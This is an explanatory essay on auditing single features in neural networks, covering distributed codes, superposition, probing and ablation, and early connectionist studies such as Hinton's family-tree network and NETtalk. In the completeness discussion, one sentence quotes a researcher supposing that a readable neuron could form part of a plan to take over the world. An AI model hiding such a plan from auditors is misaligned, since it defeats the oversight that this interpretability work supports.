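# Auditing Single Features in Distributed Neural Representations

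## What a distributed representation is and what an audit of one feature asks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another. A network that translates sentences or sorts photographs has to carry information in those numbers, such as whether a word is plural or a picture contains a dog. In a distributed representation, each piece of information lies in a pattern across many elements, and the same elements also take part in patterns for other things.

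Auditing a feature means taking one such piece of information, finding it among the numbers, naming it, and checking that the name is right. An auditor can't look up what each element of a trained network stands for, because no such record exists. The code inside is whatever resulted from adjusting the connections until the outputs were good. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a common reason for reading this code in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A language model's internals may contain reasoning steps that its written answer leaves out, and people who can see those steps can oversee the model better.

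### Units, layers and directions

Researchers call the elements units, or artificial neurons. Rumelhart and McClelland's description of them in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) still holds. (The two volumes are a central text of connectionism, the research programme of the 1980s and 1990s that modelled thinking with such networks.) A unit takes in numbers from the units connected to it, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, and adds up the products. A fixed function then turns the sum into the unit's level of activity, called its activation. Input units receive their numbers from outside the network, and output units send theirs out. Hidden units sit between them and are harder to audit, because nothing outside the network fixes what they stand for. Most networks now stack their units in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before.

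An activation vector lists the activation of every unit in one layer for one input. For a layer of three units, it might be (2, 1, 0). The vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a direction in that space is a fixed list of weights, one per unit. To read an activation vector along a direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. For the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), this gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. This number is the projection of the vector on the direction. A single unit is also a direction, since projecting on (1, 0, 0) returns the activation of the first unit. The claim that a concept has its own direction is therefore weaker and more general than the claim that it has its own unit. In current usage, a feature is a property that the network supposedly encodes, usually along one direction.

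A language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes a vector for each token up through its layers. In the layout that Arora and colleagues describe, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream. At every token and layer, an auditor can therefore read the attention output, the activations inside the MLP block, the MLP block's output, or the residual stream. The choice matters because the network applies a nonlinear function to each number inside the MLP block separately, which gives a single unit there a distinct role that an axis of the residual stream lacks. When Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that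 could carry subject–verb agreement, the sets they found among MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those among MLP outputs.

### Local and distributed codes

The standard definitions come from *Distributed Representations*, a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart in the 1986 volumes. A representation is local if the network uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element is involved in representing many entities. The example below uses three animals. The local code has one unit for each animal, while the distributed code has units for "flies", "swims" and "suckles its young".

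| Animal | Local code (bat, goose, whale) | Distributed code (flies, swims, suckles) |
|---|---|---|
| Bat | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Goose | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Whale | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

With the local code, an auditor can tell whether the input was a bat by looking at one unit, but with the distributed code no single unit is enough. The "flies" unit, for example, is active for both the bat and the goose. The bat still has a direction, given by the weights (1, −1, 1), which produce 2 for the bat and 0 for the other two animals.

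Adding a trout to the local code would require a fourth unit, but the distributed code can represent it with an unused pattern of its three units, (0, 1, 0). The distributed code works badly when two animals are present at once, because any two of the three in the table switch on all three units, so we can't tell from the pattern which two are present.

Sharing units also affects learning. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections that lead out of the chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern overlaps with that pattern, the same changes raise the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. Hinton and colleagues counted this automatic generalisation among the main virtues of distributed codes. For an auditor, it means that a connection changed to store one fact also affects many others.

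The table's right-hand code is distributed with respect to animals but local with respect to flying, which has its own unit. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, that the term "distributed representation" covers two arrangements. The first is composition, in which a network describes an object by combining independent features. The animal code does this, as would a code with some units for colours and others for shapes. The second is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units, along directions that cannot all be perpendicular. Composition helps an auditor who examines features one at a time. Twenty independent yes-or-no features can describe about a million different objects, and an auditor who understands those features doesn't need to study each object.

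### Designed and learned microfeatures

Hinton and colleagues used the term "microfeature" for the small property that one unit of a distributed pattern stands for. They treated the connections between units as "microinferences" from one microfeature to another. For example, a positive weight from "flies" to "has wings" amounts to a weak rule that flying things have wings. A pattern is stable, and so can serve as a memory, when it violates these rules less than the neighbouring patterns do.

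In many connectionist models, the modeller assigned the microfeatures. The modeller decided, for example, that unit 7 would mean "flies" and recorded this, so an auditor could look it up. Local codes, which reserve a unit for each concept, were even more convenient. Hinton and colleagues say such a unit acts as a "handle", which makes it easier for the theorist who built the network to know what its parts stand for.

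They did not think this amounted to understanding. When a modeller has put in every connection by hand, they wrote, it is easy to believe that one understands the network's behaviour, but if that behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences, "this understanding can often be illusory". For example, we could add a "lays eggs" output unit to the animal code. It switches on when its input is above zero, and its weights are +1 from "flies", +1 from "swims" and −2 from "suckles". It classifies all three animals correctly, since the goose scores 2 and the bat and the whale score −1 each. Yet a person who examined only the connection from "flies" would predict that bats lay eggs. The prediction fails even though every unit has a known and correct meaning, because the output depends on the sum of the weighted inputs. That sum is easy to do with three weights, but nobody can do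 it by eye for thousands of units that feed back into one another.

When a network learns its own code, the auditor has no list of what its units mean. Rumelhart and McClelland noted that what a unit represents can change with experience. The auditor has to infer the microfeature by presenting inputs and watching when the unit becomes active, and the same observations can support more than one reading. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts into one unit, a property called polysemanticity. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped to spread that view, proposed another reading in an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now holds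 that the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

Researchers disagree about how often a single unit of a language model has one readable meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a consensus that researchers must look past single neurons to an underlying set of sparse features. Many do this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a long list of candidate directions from activation vectors. Cammarata's recent results suggest otherwise. In 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he puts the share at roughly 90%, counting the positive and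 negative sides of each neuron separately.

Cammarata himself calls the Qwen audit preliminary. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is important but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Arora and colleagues offer firmer support for a narrower claim. In their tests, around 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, and sparse-autoencoder features did no better. Single neurons are probably more readable than most researchers believed a few years ago. How much more depends on how strictly researchers define "one meaning", which they have to settle before counting the neurons that qualify.

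### Four questions about one feature

An auditor who suspects that a language model has a feature for "this text is in French" has four questions to ask about the feature.

- *Presence*: is the concept encoded? Can one tell from the activation vectors alone which texts are French?
- *Meaning*: does the feature track the concept? Is its value high for French and low for everything else, or does it rise for any text with accented letters?
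- *Use*: does the model act on it? If one removes the direction, does the model stop continuing French text in French?
- *Completeness*: what did the audit miss? Is there a second direction, perhaps for informal French, that also steers the output?

Presence is the easiest to establish and also the easiest to overinterpret. Olah imagines a local code with one unit for every pairing of a colour and a shape. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activation vectors to predict a concept that the researcher has named) would easily detect "red" by adding up the units for red circle, red square and so on. But Olah doubts that such a network has a "red" feature at all. The information is present, but no component of the network represents it. A negative result can also mislead. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a feature can score poorly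 on a linear probe even when a nonlinear method reads it accurately.

A label for a feature's meaning may fit only the examples someone happened to check. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers took to stand for "God". On closer inspection, features of this kind turned out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to the label. Even a good label doesn't show that the network uses the feature, because a direction can track French perfectly without any later layer using it.

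To find out whether a model uses a feature, one has to interfere with the model. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this for a small piece of English grammar. They found six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model favours "essential", with a probability of 0.75. With the six neurons set to zero, it favours "crucial". Across a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the neurons shifted the predictions by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99, where zero means no change. Removing six random neurons barely changed most predictions.

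In the same experiment, the six neurons are redundant with one another, so removing any one of them does almost no damage. An auditor who tested them one at a time would have wrongly concluded that the model uses none of them.

An audit also need not take the questions in the order listed. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million prompts for neurons that repeatedly mattered together, tested the resulting groups by removing them, and only then worked out what each group was for, so they tested use before meaning. The meaning held up well in this case, since 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed their tests ended in "an".

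Shi and colleagues sort the evidence more finely, into six levels of claim:

1. Some method predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess made without them.
2. A stated type of decoder reads its value to within a stated error.
3. The researcher has recovered the direction itself.
4. The model behaves as before when a reconstruction built from the features replaces its activations.
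5. Intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the route the researcher claimed.
6. The account predicts the results of changes that it was not fitted to.

The two lowest levels correspond to presence, and the fifth to use. No level corresponds to meaning, since one can recover a direction exactly and still not know what to call it. Shi and colleagues warn against assuming that each level implies the next. For instance, one can often read a feature's values without identifying its direction, and a substitute that preserves the model's behaviour may compute that behaviour differently.

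Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish, because testing one feature does not reveal the features that nobody has found. In the Goodfire study, thousands of neuron groups, each of up to 128 neurons, account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The remaining prompts may involve computations that no small group of neurons carries out, or the search may have missed the groups that do. Nanda has a similar worry about readable neurons. He suggests that a neuron correctly labeled as representing pointed objects could still form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

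## How many concepts can share the same units

The number of concepts that can share a group of units depends on how many of them occur together. Thirty on/off units can take about a billion different patterns, but this count overstates how many concepts can share them, because a network usually has to represent several concepts at once, and their patterns then fall on the same units. Connectionists worked out versions of this result for codes they designed by hand, and interpretability researchers found it again in small trained networks.

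### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues asked how precisely n on/off units could record the position of a dot in a square. A local code divides the square into n small cells and assigns one unit to each. With 10,000 units, the cells form a 100-by-100 grid, so the code can distinguish 100 positions along each side.

Coarse coding gives each unit a large circular zone that overlaps with many others. A single active unit then places the dot only roughly, but the dot must lie where the zones of all the active units overlap, and that region is small. Hinton and colleagues measured accuracy by the number of different patterns that appear as the dot moves a fixed distance in a straight line. They derived it as follows:

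1. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so each zone on its path adds two changes, one on entry and one on exit.
2. A zone is on the path if its centre lies within one radius, r, of the line.
3. On a flat square, those centres lie in a strip of fixed length and width 2r. If the n centres are scattered evenly, their number in the strip is proportional to n × r.
4. In a space of k dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder, and its cross-section grows as r to the power k − 1.

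Accuracy is therefore proportional to n × r^(k−1). If the 10,000 zones each have a radius of one-tenth of the square's side, the strip holds about 2,000 centres, and the dot produces about 4,000 patterns as it crosses, compared with 100 for the grid. The benefit of large zones grows with the number of dimensions. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a short edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to specify. Doubling the radius makes the code for an edge 2^5 = 32 times as accurate. The accuracy of a local code grows only as the k-th root of n, so a million units would distinguish only ten steps along each of the six dimensions.

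The gain comes from each unit being on more often. A unit that is on half the time carries one bit of information. A unit in the grid is on for one position in 10,000 and carries about 0.0015 bits. A unit in the coarse code is on for about 3% of positions and carries about 0.2 bits.

Coarse coding works only if few items are present at once. When many dots crowd into the same zones, different arrangements of dots switch on the same units. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that zones should be about as wide as the gaps between the dots. If the dots are so dense that the units of a local code would be on half the time, coarse coding works worse than the local code.

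Nearby dots also have similar patterns, and so they have similar effects on the rest of the network. That suits positions better than words, since "cat" and "cot" look alike and mean unrelated things. Hinton and colleagues showed that words can share units anyway. In their scheme, each unit stands for a set of words, such as all those beginning with "ca", and sends a signal to every element of meaning that any word in the set has. An element switches on only if every active unit signals it. The right elements always pass this test, and a wrong one passes by accident with probability

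f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where p is the share of words that have the element, w is the number of words in each set, and u is the number of sets that each word belongs to. Take an element that 1% of words have, and put each word in 100 sets. With 200 words in a set there are two words for every unit, yet the chance of a false element is about 5 in 10 million. With 400 words in a set it jumps to 16%. And if 10% of words have the element, even sets of 100 words make the error almost certain. Each unit can be very unspecific, provided that the elements of meaning are rare.

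### Patterns that add up

These codes use units that are either on or off. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked mainly with graded activations and a rule connectionists had long used, that the pattern for "A and B" is the sum of the patterns for A and B. This rule improves the animal code of the previous section. A bat (1, 0, 1) and a goose (1, 1, 0) now give (2, 1, 1), which no other pair of animals produces. But a goose and a whale give (1, 2, 1), and so do a bat and two trout.

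To rule out such coincidences, the patterns must be linearly independent, which means that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky saw this restriction as a drawback because n independent patterns need at least n units.

Smolensky also calculated how much one stored item disturbs the reading of another. In a string of letters, for example, each letter fills a role ("first letter", "second letter"), and each role has a pattern. Projecting the stored sum onto the pattern for the first role retrieves the first letter. If the role patterns are perpendicular, the result contains only that letter. Otherwise it also contains the other letters, and if the patterns have equal length, each is weighted by the cosine of the angle between its role pattern and the first. At 60°, a wrong letter appears at half strength. Smolensky called this "intrusion", and interpretability researchers call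 the corresponding effect "interference", meaning the false reading that one active feature causes on the direction of another. If the patterns are linearly independent, corrected reading weights can remove it completely.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder defined distributed representation in terms of shared resources. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), identifies its essence as superposition, or "multiple contents represented over the same space". LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises his later version, in which two concepts are superposed if the same resources represent both. The resources can be units or weights, and the sharing can be partial. LibreTexts objects that this definition also covers older, non-connectionist models in which many concepts draw on one list of features. *Distributed vs. local representation* mentions Haugeland's suggestion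 that the essence of distribution may be some other property entirely.

Superposed representation in this older sense doesn't depend on the number of items. LibreTexts describes the Hopfield network, a model of memory that stores patterns in the weights between its units and can hold roughly 0.18 memories per unit. A network of 1,000 units would hold about 180 memories, all superposed in one set of weights even though there are far fewer memories than units.

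*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses "superposition" in the narrower sense of the previous section, for more features than dimensions. For example, two features could have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each feature uses both units, so the features are superposed in van Gelder's sense. But they don't interfere, because their directions are perpendicular, and they aren't superposed in the narrower sense, because there are only two of them. A third feature would introduce both interference and superposition in the narrower sense. From here on, "superposition" has the narrower meaning.

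This definition assumes that features are directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. As Elhage and colleagues state it, each feature i has a fixed direction W_i, and features active with strengths x₁, x₂, and so on produce the activation vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. This is Smolensky's sum with each pattern multiplied by a strength. The hypothesis concerns only the step from features to activations, so a feature can still be a very complicated function of the input. The claim that the hypothesis holds for every concept is separate and stronger.

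Whether a code counts as linear also depends on which features one looks for. Researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes failed to recover which squares were black and which were white, although a nonlinear probe succeeded. Neel Nanda reports in a comment published with the paper that the network instead has linear directions for "my colour" and "the opponent's colour". When he changed the activations along those directions, the network played moves that were legal on the altered board.

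Codes that break the hypothesis are possible. For example, one could store 0.37 and 0.52 in a single number, 0.352, by keeping the first decimal digit of 0.37 and appending the digits of 0.52. Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks rely much on such codes because they suspect networks use them inefficiently.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition causes interference even with just three features, A, B and C, in a layer of two units. If their directions are evenly spread, they are 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so each feature active at strength 1 adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two.

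| Active features | Activation vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one active feature, the errors are all negative. If strengths can't be negative, we can recover the exact answer by replacing every negative reading with zero and leaving positive readings alone. Networks often do this with a function called ReLU.

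When two features are active, both are read at half strength. An auditor who counts a feature as present only when its reading is above 0.75 would miss both. But if the auditor knows that at most two features are ever active at once, the vector (0.5, 0.87) can only come from A and B at strength 1. Without that knowledge, A and B at 1.5 with C at 0.5 would fit just as well, because adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the vector.

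When all three features are active, their directions cancel. Methods and later parts of the network that rely only on these two units therefore cannot distinguish this input from one with none active. If the features are independent, this happens about once in 8,000 inputs when each is active on 5% of inputs, and once in eight when each is active on half.

Features interfere less in larger layers. Two random directions in a layer of d units typically have a cosine of about ±1/√d, and because the sign varies, the errors from several active features partly cancel. With k features active at strength 1, the false reading on an inactive direction is typically around √(k/d). In a layer of 1,000 units, that is 0.1 for 10 active features and 0.5 for 250. For a given layer size, the typical error depends on how many features are active, not on how many the layer represents in total.

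### Composition and superposition

Olah illustrates his distinction between composition and superposition with coloured shapes, an example from Thorpe (1989). Four colours and four shapes make 16 objects, and a network could encode them in several ways:

- A local code has 16 units, one per object. A later unit can select any set of objects with a weighted sum, such as black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles.
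- A compositional code has eight units, four for colours and four for shapes. One weight is enough to select everything green, but no weighted sum can make the selection in the previous example.
- A dense code has four units and gives each of their 16 on/off patterns to one object. A weighted sum can't pick out most colours or shapes, and the code has no place for something in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

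Olah thinks the compositional and dense codes in Thorpe's examples follow different strategies that compete for the same patterns, although the examples are often read as points on one scale from local to distributed. A group of m on/off units has 2^m patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so n can't be larger than m. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same units can hold 2^m items, although reading them back takes a nonlinear step. On Olah's account, distributed codes generalise to new cases through composition and store more features than units through superposition, so a code gains one benefit at the expense of the other.

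Most codes can mix the two, because features rarely occur in every combination. If at most three of 100 features are active at once, there are 166,751 possible combinations, and 18 on/off units have enough patterns (262,144) to give each one its own. In one of Thorpe's mixed codes, units A and B together represent green, and units D and E together represent square. An auditor studying unit A alone would find it active for more than one colour, and would do better to look for directions across several units.

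### What training produces

These counts leave open whether a network would learn such a code by itself. Elhage and colleagues tested this with networks small enough to understand completely:

- The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which stands for a feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.
- The network compresses the list into m hidden units, with m smaller than n: h = Wx. The i-th column of the matrix W is the direction of feature i.
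- It then reads each feature back along the same direction, adds an adjustable constant called a bias, and applies ReLU: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).
- Training reduces the loss, which is the sum over all inputs and features of I_i(x_i − x′_i)². The weight I_i sets how important feature i is.

In one experiment, a network with five hidden units had to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network represented the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, regardless of how sparse the features were. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were dense. As they became sparser, it began to store extra features along non-perpendicular directions, starting with the less important ones.

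The case of two features and one hidden unit explains why. The network can give the unit to one feature and ignore the other, or it can store one feature as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Suppose the features matter equally, and leave out the bias. Ignoring a feature then costs (1 − S)/3 on average. Storing both costs nothing unless both are active, which happens with probability (1 − S)², and the average cost is (1 − S)²/3. If features are active 10% of the time, sharing is ten times cheaper. (With a bias, the network can output the ignored feature's average value, so ignoring it does somewhat better than this when features are common.)

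Elhage and colleagues found that the trained network switched abruptly between these solutions as they varied sparsity and importance. In a comment on the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind added a third solution, in which the two features get nearly the same direction. It appears when both features are important and not very sparse, and an auditor would then find one direction for two concepts.

With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, the features' directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of all features' squared projections onto that direction. In the 120° example, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. Many features in the trained networks had exactly that value. Others had 1/2, which corresponds to pairs of opposite directions, or 2/5, which corresponds to a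 pentagon.

The layout also depended on which features occurred together. The networks tended to put features that often co-occur on perpendicular directions, where they don't interfere, and features that rarely co-occur on opposite directions. When two correlated features didn't both fit, the network stored their sum and discarded the difference between them.

Networks can also compute with features that share units. A network needs two ReLU units to calculate the absolute value of one number exactly, so 100 numbers would take 200 units. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 units on this task. When the inputs were sparse enough, it approximated the absolute values of more features than it had units. Many of its units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. An auditor who looked only at the inputs that activate such a unit most strongly would see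 one clean concept and miss the rest.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI have repeated the main experiments, so the results for toy networks are solid. It is less certain how far they apply to language models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to generalise but were much less sure about the geometry. They also believed that cleanly readable neurons were rare in language models, though Cammarata's recent counts cast doubt on this. But readable neurons don't rule out superposition, since some of the toy networks had both single-feature and mixed units.

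### What an auditor can recover

Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies when one can recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small set of weighted sums. An auditor trying to recover features from an activation vector faces this problem if the linear representation hypothesis holds, because the vector is then such a set of sums. For n features of which at most k are active, the number of units required grows as k × log(n/k). Ignoring a constant factor, 100 active features out of a million need about 920 units, and 100 out of a billion need about 1,600.

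So a layer can hold exponentially many features if the number active at once stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that their toy networks face a stricter limit. Each feature in them is active at a fixed rate, so adding features increases the number active at once, and the total can grow only in proportion to the number of units. Up to the same constant, the limit is about 22 features per unit if each is active 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is active 0.1% of the time. Many features of a language model are probably far rarer. For example, Elhage and colleagues mention little-known people, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens.

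The toy network reads its features back with one set of weights and a ReLU, while an auditor can use slower and more powerful methods on the same vector. An auditor may therefore be able to separate features that the network's own readout mixes together.

This assumes that the auditor already knows the directions. Finding them from activation vectors alone is harder, and researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to do it. Finding one direction, removing it and searching what remains also fails under superposition. In the 120° example, removing A's direction leaves B and C pointing in opposite directions along a single line, so an auditor would see one feature with a positive and a negative side.

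Dense features have no comparable guarantee. A network may give a dense feature its own perpendicular direction, as the toy networks often did, but a layer has only as many perpendicular directions as it has units. If a layer represents more dense features than that, some combinations of them produce the same activation vector, and no analysis of that layer can tell those combinations apart.

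## What researchers found in the hidden units of early trained networks

In the mid-1980s, back-propagation gave connectionists a practical way to train networks with hidden units. The method calculates how each weight affects the error at the output, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Researchers then had to work out what the hidden units represented. They could interpret the units one at a time in a very small network, but for larger ones they used statistics, or removed units and measured how much performance suffered.

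### The family-tree network

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees have 12 people each and the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew, niece) give 104 facts about these people. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and should output everyone who fits. Colin has two aunts, so two output units should switch on.

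In earlier demonstrations, distributed codes had generalised well because the experimenter had given similar patterns to similar concepts. Hinton's network instead has one input unit for each of the 24 people and one for each relationship, so any two people are equally similar at the input. The person units feed six hidden units, too few for each person to have a separate one, and the relationship units feed another six. Two more hidden layers, of 12 and six units, lead to 24 output units, one per person.

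Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts, going through them 1,500 times. Its outputs were then correct for all 100, with activations above 0.8 for the right people and below 0.2 for everyone else.

The code for people was easy to read because only one person unit is on at a time. A hidden unit's response to Colin therefore depends on a single weight from Colin's input unit, plus a constant. The 24 weights into a hidden unit amount to a full list of its responses. From these lists Hinton found that:

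- Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the other units ignored this distinction, so a person and their counterpart had very similar patterns.
- Unit 2 encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation.
- Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

The input does not include nationality, generation or branch. The network learned to encode them because they make the facts easier to summarise. For instance, if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer must be old too. One rule of this kind covers many facts.

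None of the six units encoded sex, which at first surprised Hinton. He explained that this was probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, making the first person's sex redundant. For example, Christopher and his wife Penelope have the same children. The network could give them identical patterns and still answer "Penelope" when the relationship is "wife" and "Christopher" when it is "husband". One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that the network would have encoded the first person's sex too if it had been trained on a relationship such as "spouse", which leaves the sex of the answer open. But he examined the units one at a time, and information about sex could still have been spread across several of them.

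Hinton tested generalisation on the four facts he had left out, and he repeated the whole experiment from new random weights. One network got all four right and the other got three. Eight answers are a small sample, but the test was hard because the first person in each test fact had appeared during training with other answers and never with the correct one. A method based on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would therefore have favoured wrong answers. In the four cases that Hinton displays, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other tree. One would expect this error if the two families share a code, so it is indirect evidence that the network uses the code Hinton found.

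The weights were readable partly because Hinton shrank each one by 0.2% after every update, a procedure called weight decay. A weight then stays large only if it keeps reducing the error, so its final size shows how useful it is. Without decay, the network needed only 573 passes to reach negligible error. Decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so splitting a weight w into two equal halves reduces the penalty from w² to (w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2. Two units therefore sometimes developed nearly the same weights and shared one function. An auditor who removed only one of them would underestimate how much that function matters.

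### Describing a unit by the cases that activate it

Labels such as "generation" raise the question of whether the network really has that concept. Hinton avoids this question by listing the people for whom a unit is active, instead of saying that its activity means the person is old. Each unit then divides the 24 people into two sets, and in a good code these divisions help express the regularities in the facts. This is an extensional reading of a unit, because philosophers call the set of things a term applies to its extension.

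The reading is exact and an observer can check all of it, but it leaves some differences in meaning undecided. In these trees, only the people in the oldest generation have grandchildren. A unit that is active for exactly those eight people could be labelled "oldest generation" or "grandparent", and the list gives no basis for choosing between them. The labels would apply to different people only if someone added a new person, such as an elderly uncle with no children.

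Graded activations complicate labelling further. Unit 2 is half active for the middle generation, so its set has borderline members. Hinton called clear-cut sets a useful idealisation. Language models pose a bigger difficulty because nobody can list every possible input, so any label is partly a guess about inputs nobody has checked.

### Clustering the hidden patterns of NETtalk

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) analyses NETtalk, a network too large for this kind of inspection. NETtalk reads text through a window of seven letters and outputs the sound of the middle one. The analysed version has 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. It correctly pronounced 95% of the sounds in the 1,000 most common English words.

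About 20% of the hidden units were highly active for any given input, and most of the rest were nearly silent. A few units had a clear role, including one that responded only to vowels. Most took part in more than one regularity, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared whole patterns instead:

1. They listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k".
2. For each pairing, they averaged the activation of every hidden unit over all the occurrences in the training words. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each.
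3. They grouped the vectors that lay closest together, then merged the closest groups, and continued until all 79 formed a single tree. The method is called hierarchical clustering.

The tree split completely into vowels and consonants. Vowel pairings tended to group by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by similarity of sound. Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, produced nearly the same tree, although their trained weights were completely different and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another.

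Some of this structure could have come from the experimenters' choice of outputs. NETtalk's output units stood for features of speech, such as "voiced" or "nasal", so similar sounds already had similar output patterns. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, therefore trained a version with one output unit for each sound and averaged the hidden activations for 48 sounds over 1,000 new words. Vowels and consonants still separated almost completely, but the finer groups changed. Vowels now grouped by tongue position, first front or back and then high or low, and consonants grouped mostly by their usual letter. Rosenberg also changed the analysis, averaging by sound alone and measuring similarity differently, so the new outputs may not explain the whole change. The vowel–consonant split is therefore more reliable than the finer groups, which depend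 on how the network and the analysis are set up.

Rosenberg then checked the vowel groups against phonetics. He summarised the hidden patterns of ten vowels with three numbers each and fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the textbook values for tongue position (front to back) and tongue height. The fitted values correlated with the textbook values at 0.96 in both cases, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because each fit had four adjustable numbers for only ten vowels. The network also tended to confuse vowels that are close together in the mouth, though the correlations for these mistakes were 0.87 and 0.85, and neither quite reached statistical significance.

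For his most useful check, he left out the network and ran the same analysis on counts of how often each of the ten vowels is spelled with each letter in a 20,000-word dictionary. The analysis recovered tongue position almost as well as before, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation for height was lower, at 0.79, and not significant. English spells similar vowels in similar ways, which apparently nobody had described before. The hidden layer contains a map of tongue positions, but much of that map is already present in the spelling. The network may have encoded which letters a vowel is usually spelled with, in which case an auditor who labelled the pattern "tongue position" would be naming something that is only correlated with what the network encoded.

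Both studies also relied on the average pattern for each sound, which doesn't show how much the pattern varies from word to word. Neither study changed the hidden activations along these groupings to see whether the pronunciation changed.

### Principal components and grammar

Jeffrey Elman studied recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Their hidden units receive the current word and a copy of their own previous activations, so they can carry information forward. In 1990 he trained one to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. Every word had its own input unit, so the encoding did not indicate a word's part of speech. Clustering the hidden patterns still separated nouns from verbs and, within the nouns, animate from inanimate things.

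A word's role can change from sentence to sentence. "Window" is the object in "the boy broke the window" and the subject in "the window broke". Clustering shows which activation patterns are alike but reveals little about how the network moves from one to the next. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, therefore trained a network with 70 hidden units on longer sentences, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", and analysed the units' activations with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. For 70 units it gives up to 70 directions, and a researcher can plot the activations along any of them word by word.

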